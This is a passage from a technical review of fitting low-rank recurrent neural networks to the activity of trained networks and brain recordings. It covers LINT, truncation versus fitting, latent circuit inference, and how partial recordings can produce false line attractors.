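The fitted networks reproduced the activity and solved the tasks with the original readout, but their connections only partly resembled the true ones. This is possible because n affects a network only through its scalar product with the firing rates. A fit can therefore determine n only along the firing-rate patterns that occur during the trials. The rest of n barely affects the loss and presumably stays near its random starting values.

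In a single large Gaussian population, the remainder of n that Stein's lemma splits off has no effect on the activity. Valente and colleagues remove this remainder by projecting each n vector onto the space that the m and input vectors span. They call the result the effective connectivity:

$$J^{\text{eff}} = \frac1N\sum_r m^{(r)}\, n^{(r)\,T}_{\parallel}$$

For example, suppose half of the variance of n lies in the remainder, and the fitted network matches everything else but has an unrelated remainder of the same size. The two connection matrices then have a correlation of 0.5, and their effective versions have a correlation of 1. The values for evidence integration are close to these.

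With several populations, the projection can remove differences between them that the network needs. Suppose the signal inputs to the hand-built context-dependent network with two populations have variance 1. In the motion population, n then has covariance 2 with the motion input and −0.2 with the colour input, and these values swap in the colour population. The projection runs over the whole network, so it keeps only the average, which is a covariance of 0.9 with each signal in both populations. In the motion context, where the gains are 1 and 0.1, each signal then has a coupling of ½ × (0.9 + 0.09) ≈ 0.5, and the network no longer selects one of them. Projecting n separately within each population would avoid this.

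The correlation of 0.99 for context-dependent decisions therefore supports the fitted m vector, the input vectors and the network-wide overlaps, but it does not test the separate covariances in each population. The evidence for those covariances is that the fitted network reproduces the activity and solves the task.

The match-to-sample task has the closest fit to activity but the lowest correlation between effective connections. Even when the original is a low-rank network of the same type, a good fit to its activity does not guarantee the right connections.

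### Trajectories and accuracy in full-rank networks

Valente and colleagues then applied LINT to networks they had trained without a limit on rank. These also had 512 units and reached 100% accuracy. For context-dependent decisions, a rank-one network reproduced the activity accurately, and higher ranks improved the fit only marginally. For match-to-sample, a rank-two network was enough. Both reduced networks solved their task using the original readout.

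Truncating the original connection matrix worked much less well. On the context-dependent task with weak initial weights (g = 0.1), a truncated network needed rank 4 or 5 to match the rank-one fit. With other training settings it needed a much higher rank. Valente and colleagues repeated the comparison on both tasks with ten networks at each of three initial strengths. Truncation performed poorly when the initial weights were strong, but the fits were not harmed.

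The truncation here applies to the whole matrix J. Schuessler and colleagues truncated only ΔW and kept the random initial weights. This preserves more of the original network, but the result is still full-rank and has no reduced equation.

For match-to-sample, the fit also produced a flow field that can be plotted. The original network used four stable states, one of which both stored a first stimulus of type B and signalled a match. The rank-two network had the same four states, separated by four saddles around an unstable point at the origin. While a stimulus was on, it shifted the flow field so that only two of the four remained stable, which moved the activity from one state to another. The units also fell into four clusters with different mean m values, the arrangement that Beiran and colleagues had used to build rings of stable points.

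These two tasks need few latent variables. In the K-back task, the rank needed to fit a network grows with the amount the network must remember.

### Why fitting needs a lower rank than truncation

A fitted network, unlike a truncated one, can have different input vectors from the original network. For example, the linear network from the theory of training, which receives a constant input $I$, has only random recurrent connections before training. These make its activity settle at $BI$, whose squared length is $1/(1-g^2)$, compared with 1 for $I$. A fitted network with no recurrent connections can settle at the same state if its input vector is $BI$. If we instead delete the random connections and keep the input vector $I$, the settled activity loses a share $g^2$ of its squared length, or 36% at $g = 0.6$. The fit is still imperfect because the original activity changes direction from $I$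 towards $BI$ as it settles, which a single input vector cannot reproduce.

Truncation also ranks the terms of a matrix by size, which can differ from their importance for the activity. The matrix M from the introduction to singular values has one term with weight 6 and one with weight 3. If the firing rates are r = (2, 1, −2), then

$$M r = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 & 2\\ 2 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 2 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\6\\-6\end{pmatrix}$$

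When activity points along r, all of the recurrent input comes from the smaller term, because the larger term projects activity onto a vector perpendicular to r. If a network's activity always pointed along r, keeping only the larger term would remove its entire recurrent input.

Krause, Cook and colleagues, in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, found that this problem is severe in practice. They trained 20 networks of 100 noisy units on each of two tasks, context-dependent integration and producing a sine wave whose frequency depends on the input. They counted a reduced network as successful if its loss was at most four times the original's. Even by this lenient standard, an example integration network needed 88 of its 100 singular vectors, and an example sine-wave network needed 86.

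Keeping more terms did not always help. One network answered correctly for both choices in one context when truncated to rank 60, but at rank 61 it chose the same answer every time. The flow fields at the two ranks differed mainly where the activity passes at the start of a trial. A small error there sent the state towards the wrong endpoint, and the dynamics elsewhere could not correct it.

Krause and colleagues therefore looked for directions whose removal changes the flow most at the states that the network visits. Removing a direction a (of length 1) from the output side of the connections gives the matrix $J - a\,a^TJ$. At a state x, this changes the next time step of length dt by

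$$\Delta f = \frac{dt}{\tau}\,\big|\,a\cdot J\phi(x)\,\big|$$

Choosing a along the recurrent input Jφ(x) produces the largest change, and any direction perpendicular to it has no effect at that state. Krause and colleagues collected the direction of largest change at each of more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, weighted these directions by Δf, and used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions among them, which they call the operative dimensions. For the output side, these are the main directions of the recurrent input that the network receives while it performs the task. They define operative dimensions similarly for the activity patterns that the connections read.

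Reduced matrices built from operative dimensions needed far fewer terms.

| Task | Singular vectors needed | Operative dimensions, output side | Operative dimensions, reading side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine wave | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The reduced networks also followed the original trajectories closely, including in directions that the output does not read. The first few dimensions often made performance worse, because they mattered mostly late in a trial and could not sustain the dynamics at the start. When Krause and colleagues used random states instead of states along the trajectories, the resulting dimensions worked much worse. The reduction therefore depends on the states that the task produces, and there is no reason to expect it to hold far from them.

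Krause and colleagues use 15 dimensions for integration, whereas LINT uses one for a similar task. But their method only deletes parts of J, while LINT fits new connections and input vectors. Their method shows which parts of the original connections the network uses, but a flow field in 15 dimensions is too large to plot.

### Silencing the same units in both networks

A reduced network may work differently from the original even if it reproduces the original's normal activity. Valente and colleagues tested for such differences on the context-dependent task by damaging both networks. In the rank-one fit, they identified the 100 units with the strongest weights from one context cue and, among the rest, the 100 with the strongest weights from the other. A clustering algorithm found almost the same groups. Each cue saturated its own group and so blocked one of the two signals, which is also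 how the gain mechanism works in the hand-built network.

Silencing one group of units in the fitted network made it fail in one context but not the other, and silencing the other group had the reverse effect. Silencing the same units in the original full-rank network produced the same pattern, and the errors matched in detail. For instance, after losing one group, both networks kept integrating signal A when the cue indicated signal B.

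This is strong evidence because LINT had fitted only undamaged activity, and silencing a fifth of the units moves the network away from the states in the fit. The groups also did not stand out in the original network's cue weights. However, the published test covers only one network and one task, and silencing is a coarse intervention. It shows which units the network needs for each signal, but any mechanism that routed the two signals through these groups would give the same result. The evidence that the cue works by saturation comes from the units' measured gains, which changed in the same way in the original network.

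### Changing connections along the fitted directions

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, used a finer intervention, which requires a different type of reduction. Their latent circuit is a small network whose nodes have fixed roles, and every unit of the large network is a mixture of these nodes:

$$y = Qx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + f(w\,x + w_{in}u), \qquad z = w_{out}\,x$$

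Here y is the activity of the N units and x is the activity of the nodes. The columns of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and f is the rectified linear function, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The fit minimises the error in y plus the error in the task output, so task accuracy is not an independent check on the fit, whereas it is for LINT.

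They applied this to networks of 50 rectified linear units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, trained on context-dependent decisions. They chose eight nodes in advance, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The fit explained 96% of the variance in test activity. The eight nodes are consistent with LINT's single latent variable because they include the input directions, and a rank-one network with four inputs already has five dimensions of activity.

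If y = Qx holds exactly, the two networks must also change at the same rate. Substituting their equations and multiplying by $Q^T$ gives, wherever all units are above threshold,

$$Q^T J\, Q = w$$

The small matrix w is then part of J, even if J has full rank. The relation holds only approximately in practice, but it can be tested because the fit does not use J. Langdon and Engel found a correlation of 0.89 between its two sides.

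The relation also shows how to change a single connection of the small circuit inside the large network. Adding $\varepsilon\, q_i q_j^T$ to J, where $q_i$ is column i of Q, changes the connection from node j to node i by ε and leaves the rest of w unchanged. In the inferred circuit, the motion context node inhibits the colour nodes. When Langdon and Engel weakened this inhibition in the large network, colour began to influence its choices in the motion context. When they weakened the connection from the red node to the right-choice node, the network chose right less often in the colour context. Both results matched the circuit's predictions in the direction and pattern of the errors.

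They also pushed the activity along the motion axis of the latent circuit and along the axis of a linear decoder trained to predict motion strength from the activity. Both axes carry information about motion. A push along the circuit's axis shifted the choices, but a push of the same size along the decoder's axis had little effect. A direction can therefore predict a signal well without influencing behaviour.

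The best fits to each network gave nearly the same circuit. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks, fitted a circuit to each one 100 times from different starting points, and kept the ten best fits for each network. The connections of these ten had an average correlation of 0.98 with one another. Circuits from different networks varied about four times as much as fits to the same network and fell into three clusters, but in all three the context nodes inhibited the irrelevant signal.

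Inhibition is closely related to the saturation in LINT's fits, because in both cases the context cue lowers the gain of the units that carry the wrong signal. A rectified linear unit has zero slope under strong inhibition, and a saturated tanh unit has a slope near zero.

### Units that follow a latent variable without affecting it

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, offer an explanation for directions that carry a signal but have no effect. They define a latent processing unit as a set of latent variables with two properties. Their rate of change depends only on themselves and the inputs, and with suitable weights they can approximate any flow field. (The "unit" is the whole set, not a neuron.) In their main model the leak acts on the firing rates r, and

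$$\kappa_p = \frac1N\, n^{(p)}\cdot r, \qquad \tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + \tanh\Big(\sum_p \kappa_p\, m^{(p)} + \dots\Big)$$

When the leak acts on the rates, κ obeys a closed equation from any starting state. Activity perpendicular to the n vectors therefore fades without flipping a stored bit, whereas it could flip one if the leak acted on the activations.

In this model, $m_i$ determines how unit i responds to the latent variables and $n_i$ determines how it influences them. A unit with $n_i = 0$ therefore follows κ without contributing to it. Dinc and colleagues added 100 such units to a rank-two network that solved the two-channel flip-flop, along with random connections among all units that were roughly twice as strong as the low-rank ones. Pushing the original units changed the stored memory, but after the added units were pushed, the network returned to its stored state. The network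 already had low rank before the test, so the experiment confirms the reduced equation's predictions about interventions but does not measure how much of a full-rank network a reduction keeps.

They also modeled neurons whose responses drift over time by altering the m vectors while keeping n fixed. A change Δm alters the overlap of m and n by n·Δm/N. This is zero if Δm is perpendicular to n, and shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ if Δm is random. In their simulations, networks of a few hundred units tolerated perpendicular changes, and networks of a few thousand tolerated random ones. Changes along the n vectors disrupted the memory even with 300,000 units.

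In the same model, activity can span more dimensions than there are latent variables, so counting dimensions is not a reliable way to count latent variables. Suppose three units have firing rates that are zero until κ reaches 0, ⅓ and ⅔, respectively, and then rise with slope 1. At κ = ⅓, ⅔ and 1, their rates are (⅓, 0, 0), (⅔, ⅓, 0) and (1, ⅔, ⅓). These patterns span three dimensions even though there is one latent variable, and units with other thresholds would add more. Dinc and colleagues contrast this with earlier low-rank models, whose activity they describe as lying in a flat space. This is true of those models' activations, but their firing rates also curve because they are the tanh of the activations.

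### Inputs that training did not cover

Few studies have tested reduced networks on inputs outside the training range. Valente and colleagues evaluated their fits on new trials, but from the same task and input range. They point out that the match-to-sample flow field could predict what the network does after three stimuli instead of two, but they did not test this. Langdon and Engel report in one sentence that their circuit predicted activity and behaviour for inputs outside the training distribution, with the evidence in a supplementary figure.

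The most direct test used truncation. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained agents to stop in a reward zone on a track. At each step, a recurrent network receives the current speed and outputs stop or go. On half of the trials the zone is unmarked, so the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speeds. The full networks also did this when the speeds came from distributions not used in training.

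The two largest singular values of the trained connection matrices were on average about five times the mean of the others, and activity along the two corresponding directions followed the agent's location. At the speeds used in training, a network truncated to rank 5 still earned more than 75% of the rewards, although it stopped too often after the zone. Earning over 99% required rank 224 or more. At one set of new speeds, even networks of rank 128 earned no rewards on trials without a cue marking the zone, where they either failed to stop or tended to overshoot it. They still did well on trials with the cue.

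To find out why, Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single time step. This made the full network's estimate of its location wrong, but the network corrected the error on the next step. A network truncated to rank 2 just before the correction did not recover. Keeping four terms reduced the error, but matching the full network took more than 224 terms. The correction comes from many weak terms that each contribute a little to the two leading ones. When Hawes and Nolan removed these contributions, rewards on unmarked trials quickly dropped to zero. Tasks that require integration are especially sensitive to losing such contributions because small errors add up over a trial.

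Fitting often works at ranks where truncation fails, so this result does not rule out a fitted network of much lower rank that also handles new speeds. Such a fit would need training data that include the corrections, which matter most at unfamiliar speeds. If the data come only from familiar trials, omitting the corrections adds little to the loss.

Hawes and Nolan also reduced the dimensionality of the activity by holding some of its principal components (the directions in which it varies most) constant while the network ran. The first 15 components were enough for the network to get over 99% of the rewards at familiar speeds, but new speeds required more than 35. The third component appeared to matter only when the speeds differed from those in training. The sixth explained 4.1% of the variance, yet holding it constant reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%. A reduced network with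 an R² of 0.96 could therefore be missing a component the task depends on.

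## Fitting recorded activity, and fits with the wrong mechanism

When the original network is artificial, a researcher can silence its units or inspect its connections to see what the reduced network left out. This is rarely possible with brain recordings, because nobody knows the full connection matrix of a cortical area and electrodes pick up only a small fraction of its neurons. The main evidence for a fitted network is therefore that it reproduces the recorded activity.

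### Rank-one fits to monkey recordings

Valente and colleagues applied LINT to recordings from the frontal eye field, part of the prefrontal cortex, in two macaques that performed the context-dependent task with moving coloured dots. The recordings covered 727 neurons in monkey A and 574 in monkey F. Because the neurons were not all recorded at the same time, Valente and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over correct trials of the same type, which gave 72 conditions. They smoothed the averages, kept the 12 main activity patterns and subtracted each neuron's mean over conditions. They then fitted a network with one unit per neuron to 64 conditions and tested it on the other eight.

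On the held-out conditions, a rank-one network had an R² of 0.66 for monkey A and 0.57 for monkey F, and higher ranks barely improved the fit. With an added linear readout, the network also made correct choices, although LINT had not trained it to do the task. Valente and colleagues note that a purely statistical method fits the same data better but does not provide a dynamical system that generates the activity.

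The fitted connectivity values were far from Gaussian. Their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and grows with the number of extreme values, ranged from 4.9 to 62.7. A clustering algorithm separated neurons with large weights from neurons with small ones. Silencing the small-weight neurons in the fitted networks did not significantly reduce accuracy, even though they made up 570 of the 727 neurons in monkey A and 389 of the 574 in monkey F. About a fifth of the model's neurons for monkey A and a third for monkey F were therefore enough to perform the computation. This is only a prediction about the brain, because nobody silenced these neurons in the animals.

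Valente and colleagues gave the network the motion, colour and context signals and assumed that the recorded area, the frontal eye field, generates the choice from them. If another area computed the choice and sent it to the frontal eye field, the fitted network would still generate it through recurrent connections.

### Adding noise to the fitted network

LINT fits a network without noise to averaged activity, so it cannot describe how single trials differ. Pals and colleagues fit a low-rank network with noise in its latent variables and a separate model of how each measurement depends on them. Such a network has no single correct trajectory to compare with the data, so they use sequential Monte Carlo, which follows many candidate trajectories at once:

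1. Start with a set of candidate latent states.
2. Move each candidate forward one time step, to a random point near a weighted average of the network's prediction and the state that the new data suggest. The noisier the network is relative to the data, the more weight the data get.
3. Weight each candidate by how well it explains the data.
4. Draw a new set in proportion to these weights, and repeat from step 2.

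The average weights estimate the recording's probability under the network, and gradient ascent then adjusts the network to raise a lower bound on the log of this probability.

Pals and colleagues' main comparison used one minute of electroencephalogram (EEG) data, voltages from 64 electrodes on a person's scalp. An earlier method with a deterministic network needed 16 latent variables and 17,952 parameters. Their noisy network matched its scores with 3 latent variables and 3,920 parameters, and it was fitted to the raw data, which the earlier study had smoothed. They suggest that the deterministic network had to produce the recording's irregularity through complicated chaotic dynamics, which noise makes unnecessary. The number of latent variables a recording seems to need therefore depends on whether the model includes noise.

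They also fitted a rank-three network to spikes from the hippocampus of running rats. It generated new spike trains with realistic firing rates and correlations between neurons. Its latent variables oscillated at the same frequency as the local field potential, an electrical signal not used in the fitting. This match is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the spikes alone.

If φ is piecewise linear, a low rank also makes it possible to find every fixed point. A network of 100 rectified linear units has $2^{100}$ regions in which its dynamics are linear, too many to check. At rank two, activity can reach at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 of them, and checking each one requires solving only two equations. In one test, this method found all 17 fixed points of a network with an approximate ring attractor, while an approximate search using the same amount of computation usually missed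 some.

### Separating the latent variables

At rank two or more, LINT fixes the choice of latent variables by making the m vectors perpendicular, which is only a convention. In *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead divide the latent variables into groups and penalize statistical dependence between groups, while allowing variables within a group to interact.

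They tested this on 20 simulated units driven by two independent chaotic systems with three variables each. All the methods they compared reproduced the activity (R² ≈ 0.85) and recovered the overall connection matrix about equally well. Their measure of dependence between the two groups was about 0.13 with the penalty and 0.86 without it, against a true value of about 0.1. The latent variables from the penalised network also matched the true ones best.

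In recordings of 154 motor cortex neurons, two groups of two latent variables followed the horizontal and vertical position of a monkey's hand with an R² of about 0.8. The match became much worse when Li and colleagues rotated the axes by 45 degrees. Because the eight reach directions look the same after this rotation, the worse match suggests that the separation into horizontal and vertical is not arbitrary.

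The researcher has to choose the number and size of the groups. For images of a mouse's cortex, the model reconstructed the data equally well when its 12 latent variables were divided into anything from one to twelve groups. The researcher therefore cannot tell from a good reconstruction which grouping is right. The penalty also pushes the groups towards independence, even if the brain's variables are not independent.

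### One model for many conditions

A single connection matrix may not describe a brain that changes its dynamics between tasks. *JEDI* therefore gives each trial its own context vector, a short list of numbers that the second network uses to generate the low-rank weights. Training adjusts both the context vectors and the second network.

The main comparison was between this model and a version that generates full-rank matrices. Both reproduced the activity of a simulated chaotic network of 200 units and rank five under several kinds of input, but only the low-rank version generalised well across inputs. For example, its average context vector for sine inputs also reproduced trials with cosine inputs. When the input was a sine wave of increasing frequency, the eigenvalues of the low-rank matrices moved steadily outwards along the imaginary axis, as expected for faster rotation, while those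 of the full-rank matrices did not.

In the simulated network, the rhythm came from the input, but the fitted networks receive no input and have to generate the rhythm through their connections. The fit therefore has the right frequency but the wrong mechanism. The same could happen with brain recordings, where inputs from other areas are usually unknown. When the model was fitted to motor cortex recordings, its eigenvalues moved close to the edge of stability as a monkey started to reach, and its stable fixed points lay where the neural activity ended up. *JEDI* treats these as features of the motor cortex's own dynamics, but also warns that unrecorded neurons may lead to a wrong mechanism.

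### Fits to a few units

To test the effect of unrecorded units, Valente and colleagues trained a full-rank network on the context-dependent task and fitted LINT to random subsets of its units. With all units available, an unconstrained fit reproduced the activity slightly better than a rank-one fit. With few units, the rank-one fit was more robust and still performed well with only 1% of the units, or about five. Low-rank fits had a similar advantage on the match-to-sample task.

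In theory, this can happen because the equation for κ depends on the units only through averages, such as the overlap of m and n, and a small random sample can have the same averages as the whole network. A fit can also scale up the n values of the sampled units to make up for the missing units. But the test compared only activity, not flow fields, and a rank-one network already described the original network well.

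### A good fit to the wrong circuit

In 2024, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested whether a fit can distinguish two circuits that do the same job in different ways:

1. They built two linear networks of 500 units that both integrate an input signal. In one, a line attractor, one eigenvalue is 0.999 and the rest are 0.2. The other is a chain of 500 activity patterns, in which each pattern excites the next one and, at half strength, the last. Every eigenvalue of the chain is zero, so no pattern sustains itself, and the memory lasts because activity takes a long time to pass along the chain.
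2. They gave both networks the input and recorded 5% of the units.
3. They fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording.
4. They compared the time constants and flow field of each fit with those of the original network.

Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and in both the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest. Earlier studies had treated a ratio above 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. That conclusion is correct for the line attractor network but wrong for the chain, because all the chain's time constants equal τ.

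A chain of D patterns can hold a memory for roughly D time constants, so a fitted chain of five patterns would lose the memory after about 5τ. A model with so few latent variables can hold it longer only if it has an eigenvalue close to 1.

### Where the error comes from

Qian and colleagues also analysed linear networks driven by independent noise in every unit. For a long recording without a penalty on the weights, their formula for the fitted connections among the recorded units is equivalent to

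$$\hat A = B_{oo} + B_{ou}\,S_{uo}\,S_{oo}^{-1}$$

where B is the original connection matrix, S is the covariance matrix of the activity, and o and u stand for observed and unobserved units. The first term contains the true connections. In the second, $S_{uo}S_{oo}^{-1}$ is the best linear guess of the unobserved activity from the observed activity, and $B_{ou}$ passes this guess on to the observed units. The fit therefore treats input from unrecorded units as if it came from recorded ones.

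A two-unit network shows the effect. Suppose unit 2 excites unit 1 with strength 4, there are no other connections, and we record only unit 1. If the noise gives an unconnected unit a variance of 1, unit 1 has a variance of 9 and a covariance of 2 with unit 2. The formula gives unit 1 a connection to itself of 4 × 2/9 ≈ 0.89, although it has none. In the fitted model, activity decays with a time constant of 9τ instead of τ. The fitted unit has the correct variance of 9, so comparing variances would not reveal the error.

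The error does not occur when the connections are symmetric, because the fitted eigenvalues then always lie within the range of the original ones, and a line attractor remains a line attractor. In a long chain with a fixed number of recorded units at its end, the fit gives the unit that receives input from the unrecorded part a self-connection close to 1, which makes the chain look like a line attractor.

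Fits to partial recordings of low-rank networks can also give the wrong dynamics. In a strong rank-one network with random, perpendicular m and n, all eigenvalues are zero. If we record a fraction f of the units, the formula instead gives a leading eigenvalue of 2(1 − f)/(2 − f) and a longest time constant of τ(2 − f)/f.

| Units recorded | Leading eigenvalue of the fit | Longest time constant of the fit |
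|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | τ |
| 50% | 0.67 | 3τ |
| 10% | 0.95 | 19τ |
| 5% | 0.97 | 39τ |
| 1% | 0.995 | 199τ |

Qian and colleagues simulated finite recordings of 5% of the units. A rank-two network fitted to these recordings had a false line attractor, and a rank-three network had a false plane of slow states.

In tanh networks, the fitted eigenvalues can exceed 1, which makes the resting state unstable and creates false stable points and limit cycles. Qian and colleagues tried four fitting methods on low-rank tanh networks, including FORCE and backpropagation through time (which LINT also uses), and all four gave the wrong attractors. Adding hidden units to the fitted network to stand in for the unrecorded ones did not fix this.

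### Whether a rank limit helps

Limiting the rank of the fit would not prevent the error in the linear example. The fitted matrix is a product that includes B, so its rank cannot exceed that of the original network. The fit to a rank-one network has rank one but is still wrong.

Limiting a model's rank can worsen this problem if the true circuit passes activity through many directions. The chain of 500 patterns has rank 499, so a low-rank model cannot represent it. Researchers commonly choose the smallest number of latent variables that explains enough variance, and Qian and colleagues found that this rule would select at most two for either integrator. LINT's rule of stopping when a higher rank barely improves the fit is also biased toward low ranks. The small gain from higher ranks in the monkey recordings is therefore weak evidence that the frontal eye field uses a single self-sustaining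 variable.

A rank limit helps when the circuit itself has low rank and the data are scarce, because fewer parameters have to be estimated. That would explain its advantage in the 1% test and in the comparison in *JEDI*. It makes the estimate more stable but does not correct the bias from unrecorded units.

### Comparison with linear latent models

The two-unit example also shows that a model fitted to a recording of a few neurons should account for their past activity. The correlation between the activity of unit 1 now and three time constants later is 0.18 in the original network but 0.72 in the fitted one. The fit assumes that the current activity of the recorded units contains all the information useful for predicting their future activity. This assumption fails here because the history of unit 1 also carries information about unit 2.

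A linear latent dynamical system, the type of model that Qian and colleagues fitted to the integrators, does not make this assumption. It separates the latent variables x from the measurements y:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C\,x_t + v_t$$

where w is noise in the dynamics and v is measurement noise. With two latent variables, it could reproduce the activity of unit 1 exactly. In their 2021 study of linear models, Valente and colleagues compared it with a linear low-rank network, $y_{t+1} = J y_t + \epsilon_t$, in which the recorded activity drives itself. The low-rank network can match the latent model's correlations between neighbouring time steps, but generally not those at longer delays.

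The difference disappears when there are many more neurons than latent variables, because averaging over neurons then removes the measurement noise and reveals the latent state. In one of their examples, a single latent variable is multiplied by 0.97 at each step and the measurement noise is strong. For typical values of C, the corresponding factor in the matched low-rank network is about 0.70 with 3 neurons, 0.92 with 20 and 0.96 with 100. Measurement noise thus makes the memory look too short, whereas unrecorded neurons made it look too long in the two-unit example.

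With only five latent variables, the latent model also wrongly identified the chain as a line attractor, so it is not safer in general. Its advantage is that it treats measurement noise separately, as the method of Pals and colleagues does for nonlinear low-rank networks.

### How much solutions differ

A fit can also be misleading because the same task can have several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings learned qualitatively different solutions, and that their activity on the trained stimuli only partly predicted which solution each had learned.

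Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this variation in 3,400 networks trained on flip-flop memory, delayed comparison, sine-wave generation and path integration (tracking a position from speed and direction). For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different starting weights to a similar loss. They compared them in three ways:

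- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state, and measured the distance between the rules after the best rotation.
- For weights, they measured the distance between connection matrices after the best reordering of units.
- For behaviour, they measured the spread of errors when the delay or the trial was twice as long as in training.

| Change in the setting | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
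|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Training that reshapes the activity more strongly | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low rank or sparse connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The low-rank penalty was the sum of the singular values of the recurrent weights, which favours a low rank without fixing one. Huang and colleagues tested it mainly on delayed comparison and found similar effects on the other tasks. A rank limit should therefore make separate fits agree more often. But networks can agree because the same constraint rules out the same alternatives, possibly including the mechanism the brain uses.

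*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that ordinary training also misses working solutions. The method trains networks one after another and penalises each new network if its activity can be linearly predicted from that of the earlier ones. On standard neuroscience tasks, the resulting networks stored information in constantly changing activity, without fixed points or slow manifolds, which shows, as the chain does, that a lasting memory does not require an attractor. Some of them did better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions outside the training range.

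*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examines fits to a single-neuron model whose true equations are known. Fits to the neuron's current and voltage could recover its hidden states without recovering the mechanism. Adding current branches to the fitted model made separate fits more alike, but this agreement did not establish that they had recovered the dynamics.

### Checks beyond the fit

One check that needs only the existing recording is to repeat the fit with fewer and fewer neurons. In the table of rank-one fits, the longest time constant grows about tenfold when the share of recorded units drops from 10% to 1%. If an estimated time constant keeps growing as neurons are removed, it probably depends on the number of recorded neurons and is not a property of the circuit. A stable estimate is weaker evidence, because even the full recording may contain too few neurons to show the trend.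 Comparing correlations at long delays can also expose a false attractor, as in the two-unit example.

Researchers can also repeat the procedure of Qian and colleagues with rival hypotheses. They simulate a line attractor, a chain and any other plausible circuit, record the same fraction of units from each, and apply the same fitting method. If the method returns a line attractor every time, getting one from the brain recording does not favour that hypothesis over the others.

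Fitting or training several networks from different starting points also helps. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures behind the same behaviour, and recommends independent runs to separate robust features from those that arise by chance in one run. Repeated runs can reveal uncertainty, but they can't reveal a bias that all the runs share.

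Intervening in the circuit is the strongest check on a fitted mechanism. In the two-unit example, a push to unit 1 fades with a time constant of τ in the original network and 9τ in the fitted one. The silencing test with LINT provides this check for artificial networks. Ger and Barak suggest that learning can also serve as an intervention.

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues made neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys sensitive to light and then stimulated them directly. According to Qian and colleagues, the study's models with low-rank connections captured how quickly activity returned to its usual low-dimensional space after stimulation, while models with unconstrained connections did not readily predict the response. This is good evidence for a rank limit in that area, and it comes from activity outside the usual range.

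The stimulation may have to be precise to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. If it excites patterns early in the chain, the effect lasts for many time constants and resembles that of a line attractor. If it excites only the last pattern, the effect fades within about τ, but the experimenter would first have to know which pattern is last. Qian and colleagues leave open how precise the stimulation would have to be.

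## Tests on larger tasks and larger networks

Most of the networks described so far have a few hundred units, a few input channels and at most three latent variables. The method could fail on a larger task in several ways. The task might need such a high rank that the reduced network is hardly smaller than the original, or a network with a limited rank might fail to train. Even if the reduction works, it might leave too many equations to interpret.

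### How much rank a task needs

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic used the K-back task, in which the network must report the K-th most recent pulse, to test what rank a network needs. For each K from 2 to 6, they trained 512-unit networks with increasing limits on rank. The lowest rank that solved the task was K. They then trained networks without a rank limit and used LINT to fit low-rank networks to their activity. Rank K was again enough to match the original networks' activity and accuracy. The required rank therefore grew with the number of items, at one latent variable per item, at least up to six.

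No theorem requires more than one latent variable to store the signs. A single variable κ could in principle hold every sign if each +1 pulse moved it halfway to +1, each −1 pulse moved it halfway to −1, and it stayed constant between pulses. Starting from 0, the pulses +1, +1, −1, +1 would take κ to 0.5, 0.75, −0.125 and 0.4375. The final value is positive because the last pulse was +1, and it is below 0.5 because the pulse before it was −1.

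A large enough rank-one network can approximate this flow field, and its output can approximate any function of κ. But for K = 6, the readout has to divide the range from −1 to 1 into 64 intervals, each about 0.03 wide, with the correct output alternating between them, so a small error in κ would give the wrong answer. With six latent variables, each can hold a value far from zero, so the network tolerates much larger errors. The linear growth describes the solutions that training reaches and is not a mathematical minimum.

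Hawes and Nolan found much higher ranks with a different method and task. Besides the linear track, they trained agents to find a reward zone in a two-dimensional maze. One of five context cues told the agent which zone was active, and at each step it could move in one of eight directions or stop. The activity looked low-dimensional, since its two main components explained 66% of the variance.

When Hawes and Nolan truncated the connection matrix to rank 16, the agent still earned full rewards on trials where a beacon marked the zone, but only part of the rewards on unmarked trials. At rank 64 it earned full rewards on both. Its routes were still inefficient, especially on unmarked trials, and a decoder that read the agent's location from the two main components had an R² below 0.7. The routes and the decoding both kept improving as they raised the rank further.

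The weaker terms corrected errors, as they did on the track. After a one-step change in speed, the location error was more than 1.0 units of activity in a network truncated to rank 2, compared with less than 0.2 in the full network. These results concern truncation, which often needs a higher rank than fitting does, so they don't contradict the K-back result.

Training may not use all the rank it is allowed. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) trained 128-unit networks whose recurrent matrices were products of two thinner matrices, with rank limits of 8, 16, 24 and 32. The trained matrices had a significantly lower effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry most of a matrix's weight) than the matrices of the same network trained without a limit.

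A simple case suggests why. If a term has singular value s and its two factors both have length √s, gradient descent changes s at a rate proportional to s itself. Large terms therefore grow quickly, while small ones hardly change. Without the factorization, the rate does not depend on s.

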